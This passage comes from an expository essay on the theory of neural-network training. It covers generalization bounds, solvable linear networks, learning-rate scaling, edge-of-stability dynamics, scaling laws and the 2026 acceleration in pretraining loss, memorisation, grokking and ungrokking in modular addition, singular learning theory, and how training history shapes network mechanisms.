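This is a severe standard, and one failure among hundreds of comparisons need not refute a theory that claims only a limited scope. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, but many failed to predict the effect of depth in most comparisons. On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better on average than a coin flip, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found several that predicted it well. The two studies used different networks, and most of the networks in Jiang and colleagues' study used dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Nguyen (2026) says in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity we measure on Earth also keeps the Moon in orbit.

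### How a true bound can rank networks wrongly

A generalization bound is an upper limit on the gap between training and test error, and it can be large for reasons unrelated to the gap. Suppose network A has a gap of 0.1 and a bound of 300, and network B has a gap of 0.2 and a bound of 200. Both bounds are true, but choosing the network with the lower bound would select B, which has the larger gap. If changing the depth multiplies the bound by ten but barely affects the gap, ranking networks by their bounds will mostly rank them by depth.

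Tight bounds can mislead too. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, analyzed the kind of compression bound that produced the 16.6% figure. This bound adds the compressed network's training error to a penalty for its description length. In their tests, the training error was large and grew with the number of training images, because the compressed network no longer fitted them all, while the penalty hardly changed. The bound was close to the test error mainly because compression had damaged the network's performance about as much on training images as on new ones. That doesn't explain why the original network, which makes almost no training errors, does well on new images.

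### Correlation without explanation

Dziugaite and colleagues show how a bound on error can depend on a quantity that doesn't affect the error. A linear classifier answers yes if w · x is positive and no if it is negative. Multiplying every weight by ten after training changes none of its answers, so its error stays the same. Yet there is a valid bound for such classifiers that depends on the size of w. The bound is informative as long as a support vector machine chooses the weights, because this training method picks the smallest weights that separate the two classes by a fixed margin, so their size reflects how well separated the data is.

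The same problem arises in deep networks. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next can leave every output unchanged, while the sum of the squared weights may change a great deal. Weight decay, which keeps that sum small during training, often improves test accuracy. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that this doesn't make the sum a reliable guide to which of many networks generalises best. A measure can also be correlated with the gap only because a training setting, such as the learning rate, affects both.

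The path norm isn't affected by this kind of rescaling, but Zhang and Louis found that it still depends heavily on how a network is trained. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on pictures of clothing. With one version of gradient descent, the path norm was about 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another version and the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and rose and fell as the sets grew. The test error was much the same both times.

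A measure based on what a network computes, rather than on its weights, did better. It uses the probability P that random weights fit the training labels, with log₂(1/P) roughly taking the place of B in the bound. Zhang and Louis estimated P with a Gaussian process, using simplified two-class versions of the data. The resulting bound correctly ranked the datasets by difficulty, from handwritten digits to clothing to CIFAR-10, and it fell along with the error as the training set grew. A leading measure based on weights gave almost the same values for all three datasets. But P doesn't depend on how the network is trained, so this measure can't explain why networks trained with one learning rate generalise better than those trained with another.

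Cheng and colleagues asked whether earlier tests had failed because they combined two separate factors, sharpness and complexity, into one number. They looked at pairs of networks in which one was both less sharp and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the *larger* generalisation gap. With suitable definitions, the two factors together explained differences in generalisation well in most settings. Results improved when sharpness was measured with larger changes to the weights and complexity was measured from the network's outputs. The count leaves out every pair in which one network is sharper and the other more complex, so it tests only part of the ranking. Even the best measures failed in some settings, and Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the measurements were too crude or a third factor was missing.

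## What can be predicted about a training run in advance?

Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that predicts what will typically happen, whereas generalisation bounds only limit how badly a network can do. The predictions should be precise enough for an experiment to refute them. They call the theory *learning mechanics*, because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through ordinary space. It would mostly describe coarse quantities such as the loss, just as the physics of gases gives the pressure without following each molecule. They compare their programme to physics, and research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology.

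Simon and colleagues give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is possible. Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Very large networks often behave more simply than small ones. Short equations fit some quantities measured in real training. Theorists have worked out the effects of some training settings, such as the learning rate. Finally, networks with different designs often end up alike. For example, several image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small or hand-built networks, and they want it to specify where it fails.

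### A network whose training we can solve

Consider a network with two layers, one weight in each, and no σ or ReLU. It multiplies its input x by a and the result by b. The right output is sx, and the inputs have an average square of 1, so the loss is

$$L = \tfrac12 (s - ab)^2$$

Only the product u = ab affects the output, so a single weight could represent the same functions. The second layer changes only how the network learns.

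With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion, where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Each weight moves against its own gradient:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

Suppose the weights start out equal, which theorists call a balanced start. The two equations treat them alike, so they stay equal, and a² = b² = u. The product then obeys

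$$\frac{du}{dt} = b\,\frac{da}{dt} + a\,\frac{db}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(s - u) = 2u(s - u)$$

If u starts at u₀, the solution is an S-shaped curve, and setting u = s/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of its target:

$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(s/u_0 - 1)}{2s}$$

With u₀ = 0.001, the half-way time is about 1.04 for a strong target (s = 4) and 3.45 for a weak one (s = 1). The table compares these times with those of a network that has a single weight starting from zero.

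| Network | Time to 10% of target | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, s = 4 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.31 |
| Two layers, s = 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| One weight, any s | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

A single weight takes equally long to learn strong and weak targets. With two layers of one weight each, each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor, so both weights change slowly while they are tiny. Their product u at first grows exponentially at the rate 2s, where s is the strength of the target, so the network learns a strong target long before a weak one.

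Larger linear networks have many inputs and outputs, so they have many patterns to learn at once. A pattern here is a combination of inputs that goes with a combination of outputs, and s is its strength. As Simon and colleagues recount, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in 2014 that each pattern follows its own copy of the equation above if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable and the starting weights are lined up with the patterns. For a network with the two patterns in the table, the loss drops from 8.5 to about 0.5 around t = 1, stays near that level for a while, and then falls to zero as the network learns the second pattern. Learning takes longer when the starting weights are smaller. Lowering u₀ to a millionth moves the half-way times to 1.90 and 6.91, which doubles the gap between them.

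Ordinary networks are not linear, but they also tend to learn simple things first. Biderman and colleagues describe evidence that classifiers first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then how pairs of input values vary together, and then more complicated statistics. Early in training, a language model's predictions reflect how common each word is, and soon afterwards how common pairs of words are, and then triples. OpenFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to learn the dimensions of space one after another, so its early predictions look like flattened versions of the final ones. This closely resembles the linear case, but Biderman and colleagues don't know whether any existing theory could have predicted it.

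### Choosing a learning rate for a model nobody has trained

The digit program's textbook describes choosing a learning rate by trying several. That is practical for a 74-line program but not for a model that takes months to train, and a learning rate that works well for a small model may work badly for a large one.

Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs of about the same size. Its starting weights are random, so the inputs' contributions partly cancel, and the total grows only like √n. The changes to the weights during training tend to push the total in the same direction, so their combined effect grows like n. Going from 256 inputs to 4,096 makes n 16 times as large, so keeping the neuron's behaviour about the same requires starting weights a quarter as large. With a learning rule like Adam, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, it also requires dividing the learning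 rate by 16.

Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for each part of a network, writing the learning rate as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^{c}$$

where the theory supplies the exponent c and experiments on a small model supply η₀. Simon and colleagues reproduce a test from 2022 with transformers of different widths, trained on text from Wikipedia. With the standard settings, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. With Yang's settings it stayed nearly constant, so a search on a narrow, cheap model gave the right value for a wide one. In a podcast from Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, Simon compared this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one. The test is informative only if the engineer knows how strength changes with size. According to Simon, companies used the method a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

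This is one of the few cases in which theory has changed how people train large models, but the theory is incomplete. It describes networks whose width goes to infinity, while the width of a real model is much smaller than the size of its dataset. The method is useful because the best settings stop changing at fairly modest widths, and researchers have only begun to explain why.

Studying infinite width also revealed two kinds of training. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues repeated, a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. The runs differ only in a number that multiplies the network's output. When that number is 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and gather around the directions that the three neurons use. When it is 30, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls. Theorists call the first regime rich and the second lazy. They can predict a lazy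 network's test error accurately because its training reduces to a solvable linear problem. But a lazy network doesn't learn new features, and the predictions often overestimate how many examples an ordinary network needs.

### Following the weights through training

The usual argument that gradient descent lowers the loss assumes small steps. To see how small, take a single weight w with the loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The gradient is λw, so one step gives

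$$w \rightarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w$$

With a learning rate η of 0.02 and a curvature λ of 95, each step multiplies the weight w by −0.9, so w alternates in sign but shrinks toward zero. With a curvature of 105, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and after 50 steps it is more than 100 times as large as it was at the start. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at λ = 2/η, which is 100 here.

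Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that successful training can run close to this boundary. They trained three kinds of network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using every training image at each step, and measured the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. The curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then hovered there. So we can use the learning rate to predict the curvature at the trained weights, and halving the rate should double the curvature.

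The weights don't fly apart, because the jumping itself moves them towards flatter places. Add a second weight v that affects how curved the loss is in the direction of w:

$$L = f(v) + \tfrac12\,\lambda(v)\,w^2$$

As w jumps back and forth, its average is zero, but the average of w² is some positive number q. On average, v therefore moves according to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -f'(v) - \tfrac12\, q\, \lambda'(v)$$

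The first term lowers the loss as usual, and the second lowers the curvature. If the curvature rises above 2/η, the jumps grow and q grows with them, which strengthens the push towards lower curvature. If the curvature falls below 2/η, the jumps die out and the push disappears.

In 2025 Cohen and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole training runs. Their equation predicts the smoothed path of all the weights, which is much more detailed than predicting a final score. Simon and colleagues report that its predictions closely match the paths of realistic networks. But the equation covers only training in which every step uses all the data, whereas most training, including the digit program's, uses small random batches. No one can yet explain quantitatively why the curvature of ordinary networks rises. Solving the equation also requires calculating the network's gradients along the way,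 so it helps explain what the learning rate does but doesn't replace training.

### Scaling laws

For the people paying for a large model, the most useful forecast is how low its loss will be. A **scaling law** is an equation, fitted to past training runs, that relates the loss to computing power, the amount of data or the number of weights. For computing power C it has the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

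L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. The other term is the part of the loss that more computing power can remove. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L - L_\infty) = \log a - b \log C$$

If removable loss is plotted against computing power with both on logarithmic scales, the runs lie on a straight line, which can be extended to runs nobody has done. Suppose b = 0.05 and a small run has a loss of 2, of which 1 is removable. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the removable part by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89, so the predicted loss is 1.89. With 10,000 times as much, the predicted loss is 1.63.

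The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted this equation to models it had trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The company used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on code from its own codebase, and the prediction was very accurate. Biderman and colleagues write that companies still use such curves to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong.

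Nobody knows for certain why the curve has this shape. One candidate explanation connects it with the steps in the linear network. Suppose a task consists of many small skills, the k-th most common skill matters in proportion to k^−(1+α), and the network learns them in order. After it has learned n of them, the loss that remains is roughly

$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

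This is a smooth power law, even though each skill arrives suddenly. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that fits this idea, in which particular skills improved suddenly while the loss curve stayed smooth. But there are several rival explanations, including some based on the geometry of the data, and the architecture and learning rule may also matter. Simon and colleagues say a decisive test would be to calculate b in advance from the data and the rest of the recipe. No theory can yet do this reliably for realistic training.

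### What happened to the curve in 2026

A language model's training starts with pretraining, where it learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, averaged over all tokens. This average is also called log-perplexity, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about e⁻⁰·⁹¹ ≈ 0.40.

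Companies seldom publish the loss of their best models. OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), to propose loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Almost three years later, GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's.

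Then the loss began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast that extended the first line by nine months would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the second line gives almost 0.12.

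This doesn't refute scaling laws, because those lines plot the loss against the date. A scaling law forecasts the loss for a given amount of computing power, and only if the rest of the training procedure stays the same. OpenAI's chart doesn't show how much computing power each model used, which is why Raschka would like to see it redrawn. Under the scaling equation, if computing power grows by the same factor every year, the same fraction of the loss that is left to remove disappears each year, so the yearly falls get smaller. For the yearly falls to become seven times as large, OpenAI must have increased its computing power much faster than before, changed the procedure, or both.

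The pseudonymous forum user gw thinks it was both (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and by most accounts OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. If so, the break came from delayed progress arriving all at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks any other explanation has to be better than this one to replace it.

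Changes in procedure can certainly have large effects. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since a comparison of losses would have been unfair to models trained on different text. The newer data was worth 12.0 times as much computing power, and the newer recipes 3.7 times as much. In the simplest case, an improvement worth a factor of k changes the scaling law to

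$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,(kC)^{-b}$$

A forecast from the old curve will then overestimate the loss of every new model. With b = 0.05 and k = 12, the removable part of the loss is about 12% lower than forecast. New data might also change a, b or L∞, which would make forecasts from old runs even less accurate.

The measurements have problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports concerns that the chart's shape may be partly an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. The company also changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If a text that used to take 1,000 tokens now takes 900, each token is harder to predict on average, and a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 1.00 without the model getting any worse. Because that change came in 2024, it could hide some earlier progress but couldn't have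 caused the break in 2026.

Like a scaling law, Balmer's formula for hydrogen's spectral lines fitted its data without explaining them. The formula kept working because hydrogen stays the same. But a scaling law describes a training procedure that its users are trying to improve, and the equation doesn't show which improvements will make its predictions wrong. GPT-4's loss was predictable partly because OpenAI trained the smaller models used for the prediction in the same way.

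### Abilities and memorised texts

Forecasting the loss correctly isn't enough to predict what a model will be able to do. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, treats the loss as a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

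Even for pretraining, people have mostly matched losses to abilities after the fact. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki's post associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki does forecast that further "transformative capabilities" will appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but this will be hard to score because many different abilities could count as transformative. Researchers have had more success with narrower targets, and Biderman and colleagues cite several groups that forecast scores on particular benchmarks.

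People would also like to forecast memorisation, because a model that can recite parts of its training data may reveal private information. A text usually has to appear several times in the training data before a model memorises it word for word, and many apparent exceptions are standard templates that the model could reconstruct.

Biderman and colleagues recount how researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise texts it sees late in training. Their first experiments suggested that the order of the texts made no difference, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. But models also seem to memorise especially readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training. Before that, they have more unused capacity but may not yet have learned enough language to store a text exactly.

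None of this is enough to predict which texts a large model will memorise from a dataset in a fixed order. In 2023 Biderman and colleagues tried to forecast this from smaller models and from partly trained versions of the large one. The partly trained versions gave better forecasts, but the researchers concluded that neither method was good enough, and the question is still open. The loss is much easier to predict because it averages over so many texts that any one of them hardly affects it.

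### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues propose judging a science of training by three abilities, each harder than the last. Predicting means forecasting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervening means noticing that a run is likely to produce a model with undesirable properties and changing the run to prevent this, for example by changing the data before the model has memorised a sensitive text. Designing means choosing the model's properties first and then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them.

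All three are possible for the small linear network. We can calculate when it will learn each pattern, stop training at t = 2 to keep the strong one and almost none of the weak one, or choose starting weights that put the two further apart. For large models, companies can forecast the loss and choose a good learning rate, but even apparently simple design problems remain unsolved. For example, a developer might want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as official employment statistics would suggest. Using the same proportions in the training images doesn't work, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

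They regard the three abilities as necessary signs of understanding, since a theory that predicts nothing and guides no action is hardly a theory. But they don't think these are sufficient. Someone can predict a property by fitting a curve to earlier runs, as with scaling laws, without knowing what drives it. The same is true of design. A developer who trained thousands of image generators on different mixtures of pictures might eventually find one with the right proportions in every profession without knowing why that mixture worked.

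## Why did training produce this mechanism and not another?

The networks that add modulo 113 memorised their training pairs early and learned to answer the other pairs thousands of passes later. **Grokking** is the name for this late jump from memorising to generalising. Knowing that the finished network adds angles on circles doesn't explain the jump, because the network already got every training pair right before it used that method.

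### Two circuits that both fit the data

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, suppose that such a network contains two circuits. One memorises the training pairs and the other really adds. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\text{loss on the training pairs} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term of the loss keeps falling as the right answers' scores grow, even after the network gets every answer right, because it becomes more confident. The second term is weight decay, which grows with the sum of the squared weights. Training therefore favours whichever circuit produces larger scores from weights of the same size. Varma and colleagues call such a circuit more efficient.

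The adding circuit works on new pairs without any change, but the memorising circuit has to store each one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a certain score requires squared weights totalling 500 in the adding circuit and 0.5 per training pair in the memorising circuit. With 500 training pairs, memorising needs the smaller total, 250. At 1,000 pairs the two totals are equal, so 1,000 is the critical dataset size. With 3,831 pairs, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues, memorising needs about 1,900, so weight decay favours adding.

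To explain the delay, we must also assume that the adding circuit forms more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked in a simulation that these assumptions are enough. They replaced the circuits with two fixed tables of answers and let training adjust only the strength of each. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so it grew slowly from a small starting value, as in the two-layer linear network. The test loss fell late, as in grokking. The test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and there was no delay when both tables could grow equally fast.

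### A network that forgets how to add

The simulation had the explanation built in, so the tests on real networks matter more. Varma and colleagues first measured efficiency by comparing networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks whose scores came almost entirely from the waves that the adding algorithm uses. As predicted, when the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, and the adding networks didn't. Efficiency also depended heavily on the starting weights.

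A stranger prediction is that a network that already adds perfectly should lose that ability if it is trained further on fewer pairs than the critical number, because memorising then becomes the more efficient method. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until they made no mistakes, then continued with only a subset. When the subset was smaller than a threshold size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell sharply to nearly zero, even though the further training had introduced no new data.

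The theory also implies that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect the threshold, because it scales the penalty on both circuits equally. The accuracy curves for different strengths nearly overlapped, and the results were similar on other tasks.

The theory allowed, but didn't require, a network near the critical size to end up with a mixture of both circuits and get only some new pairs right. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended this way, and one of them reached 83% accuracy on new pairs. This is weaker evidence, because other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, and the six might have done the same with more training.

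Ungrokking is the most convincing result, since nobody had reported it before and the threshold could easily have moved with weight decay. But the theory doesn't explain why the adding circuit forms slowly. It also relies on weight decay, and networks sometimes grok without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect in those cases. We saw this effect in the model with two weights, which ended at the smallest weights that fit its example.

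### How long does the delay last?

If weight decay were the only force acting, each step would multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is now the strength of weight decay. The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) would fall from N₁ to N₂ in about

$$\frac{\ln(N_1/N_2)}{\eta\lambda}$$

steps. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, halving the norm takes about 690 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay of this logarithmic form, and its method for forecasting the delay at the moment of memorisation was off by 34.6% on average. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a mean error of 17.7% on 26 runs whose settings differed from the one used for calibration. The delays in those runs varied 41-fold. Runs with identical settings already differ by about 20%, so a better forecast would be hard to make.

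It is disputed whether the size of the weights really controls the delay, because some networks grok while their weights are growing. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by intervening during training. After each step, they rescaled the weights to keep the norm at a chosen multiple, ρ, of the value at which an undisturbed network generalises. The networks learned to add at every norm tried, but the time they took followed

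$$T \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubled the time. None of the six runs in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* generalised when the experimenters froze the norm or the weight decay, perhaps only because they needed more time. The law also has a limited range. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, changed the effect because the size of the weights no longer sets the size of the outputs. Most language models contain a component of this kind.

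### Why does the network use waves?

Varma and colleagues take the adding circuit as given. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why that circuit consists of waves, when a network can add modulo p in other ways. They studied a network whose neurons square their input. Each neuron has three lists of p numbers, u, v and w, and the network computes

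$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{\text{neurons}} (u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$$

The margin is the smallest gap, across all input pairs, between the right answer's score and the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Larger weights increase the margin, so a fair comparison holds their overall size fixed. An earlier theorem shows that if the penalty on the weights is extremely small, the network with the lowest total loss also has the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues could therefore look for the networks with the largest margin without simulating any training.

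We can write any list of p numbers as a sum of waves. Let û(j) be the strength and phase of the wave with frequency j in the list u, and similarly for v and w. On average over all pairs and wrong answers, a neuron adds to the gap an amount proportional to

$$\sum_{j \ne 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j)$$

while the total of the squared strengths is fixed. Suppose a neuron puts everything into one frequency and the sum comes to 1. If it splits its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2, and each product of three strengths falls by a factor of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. The two products then add up to only 0.71. A neuron does best with a single frequency.

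Morwani and colleagues prove that, with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin uses every frequency at least once, and each of its neurons uses only one. When they trained networks of this design, the margin approached the predicted value and almost all of each neuron's strength was in one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, about 90% of each neuron's strength was in one frequency. A version of the argument applies to the networks that shuffle five cards, where each neuron should use a single kind of matrix.

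This does derive a mechanism from the goal of training, but it requires neurons that square their inputs, an unusual penalty, and training on all the pairs. One of its predictions also fails for the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, which used only three to five of the 56 available frequencies. A theorem about the best possible network also can't explain how gradient descent reaches that network.

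### A race inside each neuron

The same sum suggests how it gets there. Each of the three strengths in a product grows at a rate set by the other two. If all three equal m and their phases match, then, in suitable units of time,

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = m^2, \qquad m(t) = \frac{m_0}{1 - m_0 t}$$

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Suppose one frequency starts at 0.011 and another at 0.010. By t = 90 the first has reached 1.1 and the second only 0.1, so the first has gone from 10% larger to eleven times as large. The equation stops applying soon afterwards, because the growing scores reduce the loss, which reduces the gradient.

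*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a fuller version in which the phases matter too. The frequency that starts out strong and with well-matched phases comes to dominate the neuron. In a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained on addition modulo 23, each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies. If frequencies compete in the same way in transformers, that would explain why networks with different starting weights ended up with different frequencies.

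The proof covers networks whose neurons square their inputs and whose weights start small. To justify using squaring neurons, he and his colleagues replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a square, and the network still got every sum right. When they used a cube instead, accuracy fell to 3.6%.

Their description of grokking doesn't quite match that of Varma and colleagues. When the network had memorised the training pairs, each neuron already had a leading frequency, along with remnants of other frequencies that helped fit those pairs. Weight decay then removed the remnants. On this account, the memorising network is a messy version of the adding network, whereas Varma and colleagues treat the two as separate circuits. The experiments used different architectures and different shares of the data, so each description could be right for the networks it covers.

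*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a similar network that learns its frequencies one at a time, much as the linear network learns its patterns. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that showing how waves can solve the task doesn't explain why training finds them, and tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

### Solutions that take up more room

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives another reason for preferring one solution to another, and doesn't need weight decay. It considers how many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well. For a region of weights with average loss L on n examples, the theory approximates a cost by

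$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

and predicts that the region with the lowest F dominates. Here λ is the learning coefficient, which is small when many changes to the weights barely affect the outputs. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 10 and an accurate one has λ = 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.02. The crude one has the lower cost until n reaches about 20,000, after which the accurate one takes over. Truong and colleagues summarise the theory as treating learning as a passage through such phases.

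Most tests have used small models. In linear networks, where theorists can calculate λ exactly, numerical estimates come close to the exact values. In a toy model that compresses a few features, training moved between arrangements that theorists had already listed. But the formula describes a statistical method that considers every possible setting of the weights, and nobody has proved that gradient descent on a large network makes the same trade-off.

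### Cuckoos and leftovers

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop, argues that people misread finished networks when they ignore how the networks formed. *Interpretability Creationism*, Saphra's essay, begins with the cuckoo. Europeans once thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was showing a guest Christian hospitality. Once people considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved, they could see that the host was a dupe. In the version published as The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, the title refers to methods that look only at a model's final state. Saphra accepts that gradient descent isn't literally evolution. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), Saphra adapted a saying of the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." (Stochastic gradient descent is the version that estimates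 each gradient from a few examples, as the digit program does.)

The best example is neurons that respond to a single class, which Leavitt and Morcos had found to be harmful in finished networks. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) tracked these neurons through training. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose during the first few passes through the data, fell quickly over the next few, and then settled at a different level in each layer. Ablating selective neurons did much more damage during the early peak than later. An experimenter with only the finished network could not have known that these neurons had once been useful.

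Training history can also complicate a mechanism that does work. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the score of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model continue the next "Mrs" with "Dalloway". According to Biderman and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models get better at learning from the text in front of them. Later work found that this ability can fade, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. Varma and colleagues report that one group saw the ability fade without weight decay but persist with it. They suggest that efficiency explains this too, since copying from context works for any text, but they didn't test the idea.

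### Delaying a mechanism to see what depends on it

Two things can develop together without one causing the other, so Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, changed the point in training at which a mechanism formed. They studied BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. During training, some of its attention heads suddenly began to attend from a word to its grammatical neighbours, such as from a noun to the adjective that describes it. Soon afterwards, the model got much better at a test of preferring grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones.

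To control the attention, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{missing words}} + \lambda \sum \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

In this formula γ is the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words, and λ is a number the experimenters choose. A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative one encourages it.

When researchers penalized attention between grammatically linked words throughout training, the model never showed the improvement in grammar seen in ordinary training. Ablating attention heads in a finished model couldn't have shown this, because ablation only tests whether the trained model needs those heads. One weakness of the experiment is that grammatically linked words are often next to each other, so the penalty may also have blocked other uses of attention between nearby words.

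Encouraging the attention pattern throughout training helped at first but produced a worse model later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than ordinary training, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer runs. Chen and colleagues think that the pattern competes with another useful strategy, which the model learned at around 6,000 steps when they suppressed the pattern. Ending the suppression around then gave the worst results. So a mechanism can be necessary for one ability and still hinder others if it forms too early.

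### Predicting a picture from the training images

The theories of modular addition predict what kind of mechanism will form. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) predicts the individual pictures a trained network will generate.

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. During training it sees images with noise added and learns to estimate the originals. Suppose the noisy picture is x, the training images are y₁, y₂ and so on, shrunk by a factor s as the noise was added, and the noise has variance σ². The best possible estimate of the original is an average of the training images with weights

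$$W_i = \frac{e^{-\|x - s y_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|x - s y_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}}$$

so images that resemble x count more. Each step moves x towards the images with the largest weights, which increases those weights further, until a single training image remains. A perfectly trained model would therefore only produce copies. Real models produce new pictures, so something must prevent them from learning the ideal rule.

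Kamb and Ganguli propose that the architecture prevents it. A convolutional network computes each pixel from a small patch around it (locality) and applies the same rule everywhere in the image (translation symmetry). They worked out the best estimate a model could make under these constraints. The formula has the same form, but it compares patches of the noisy picture with patches from anywhere in any training image. Different parts of the picture can then move towards different training images, producing a mosaic.

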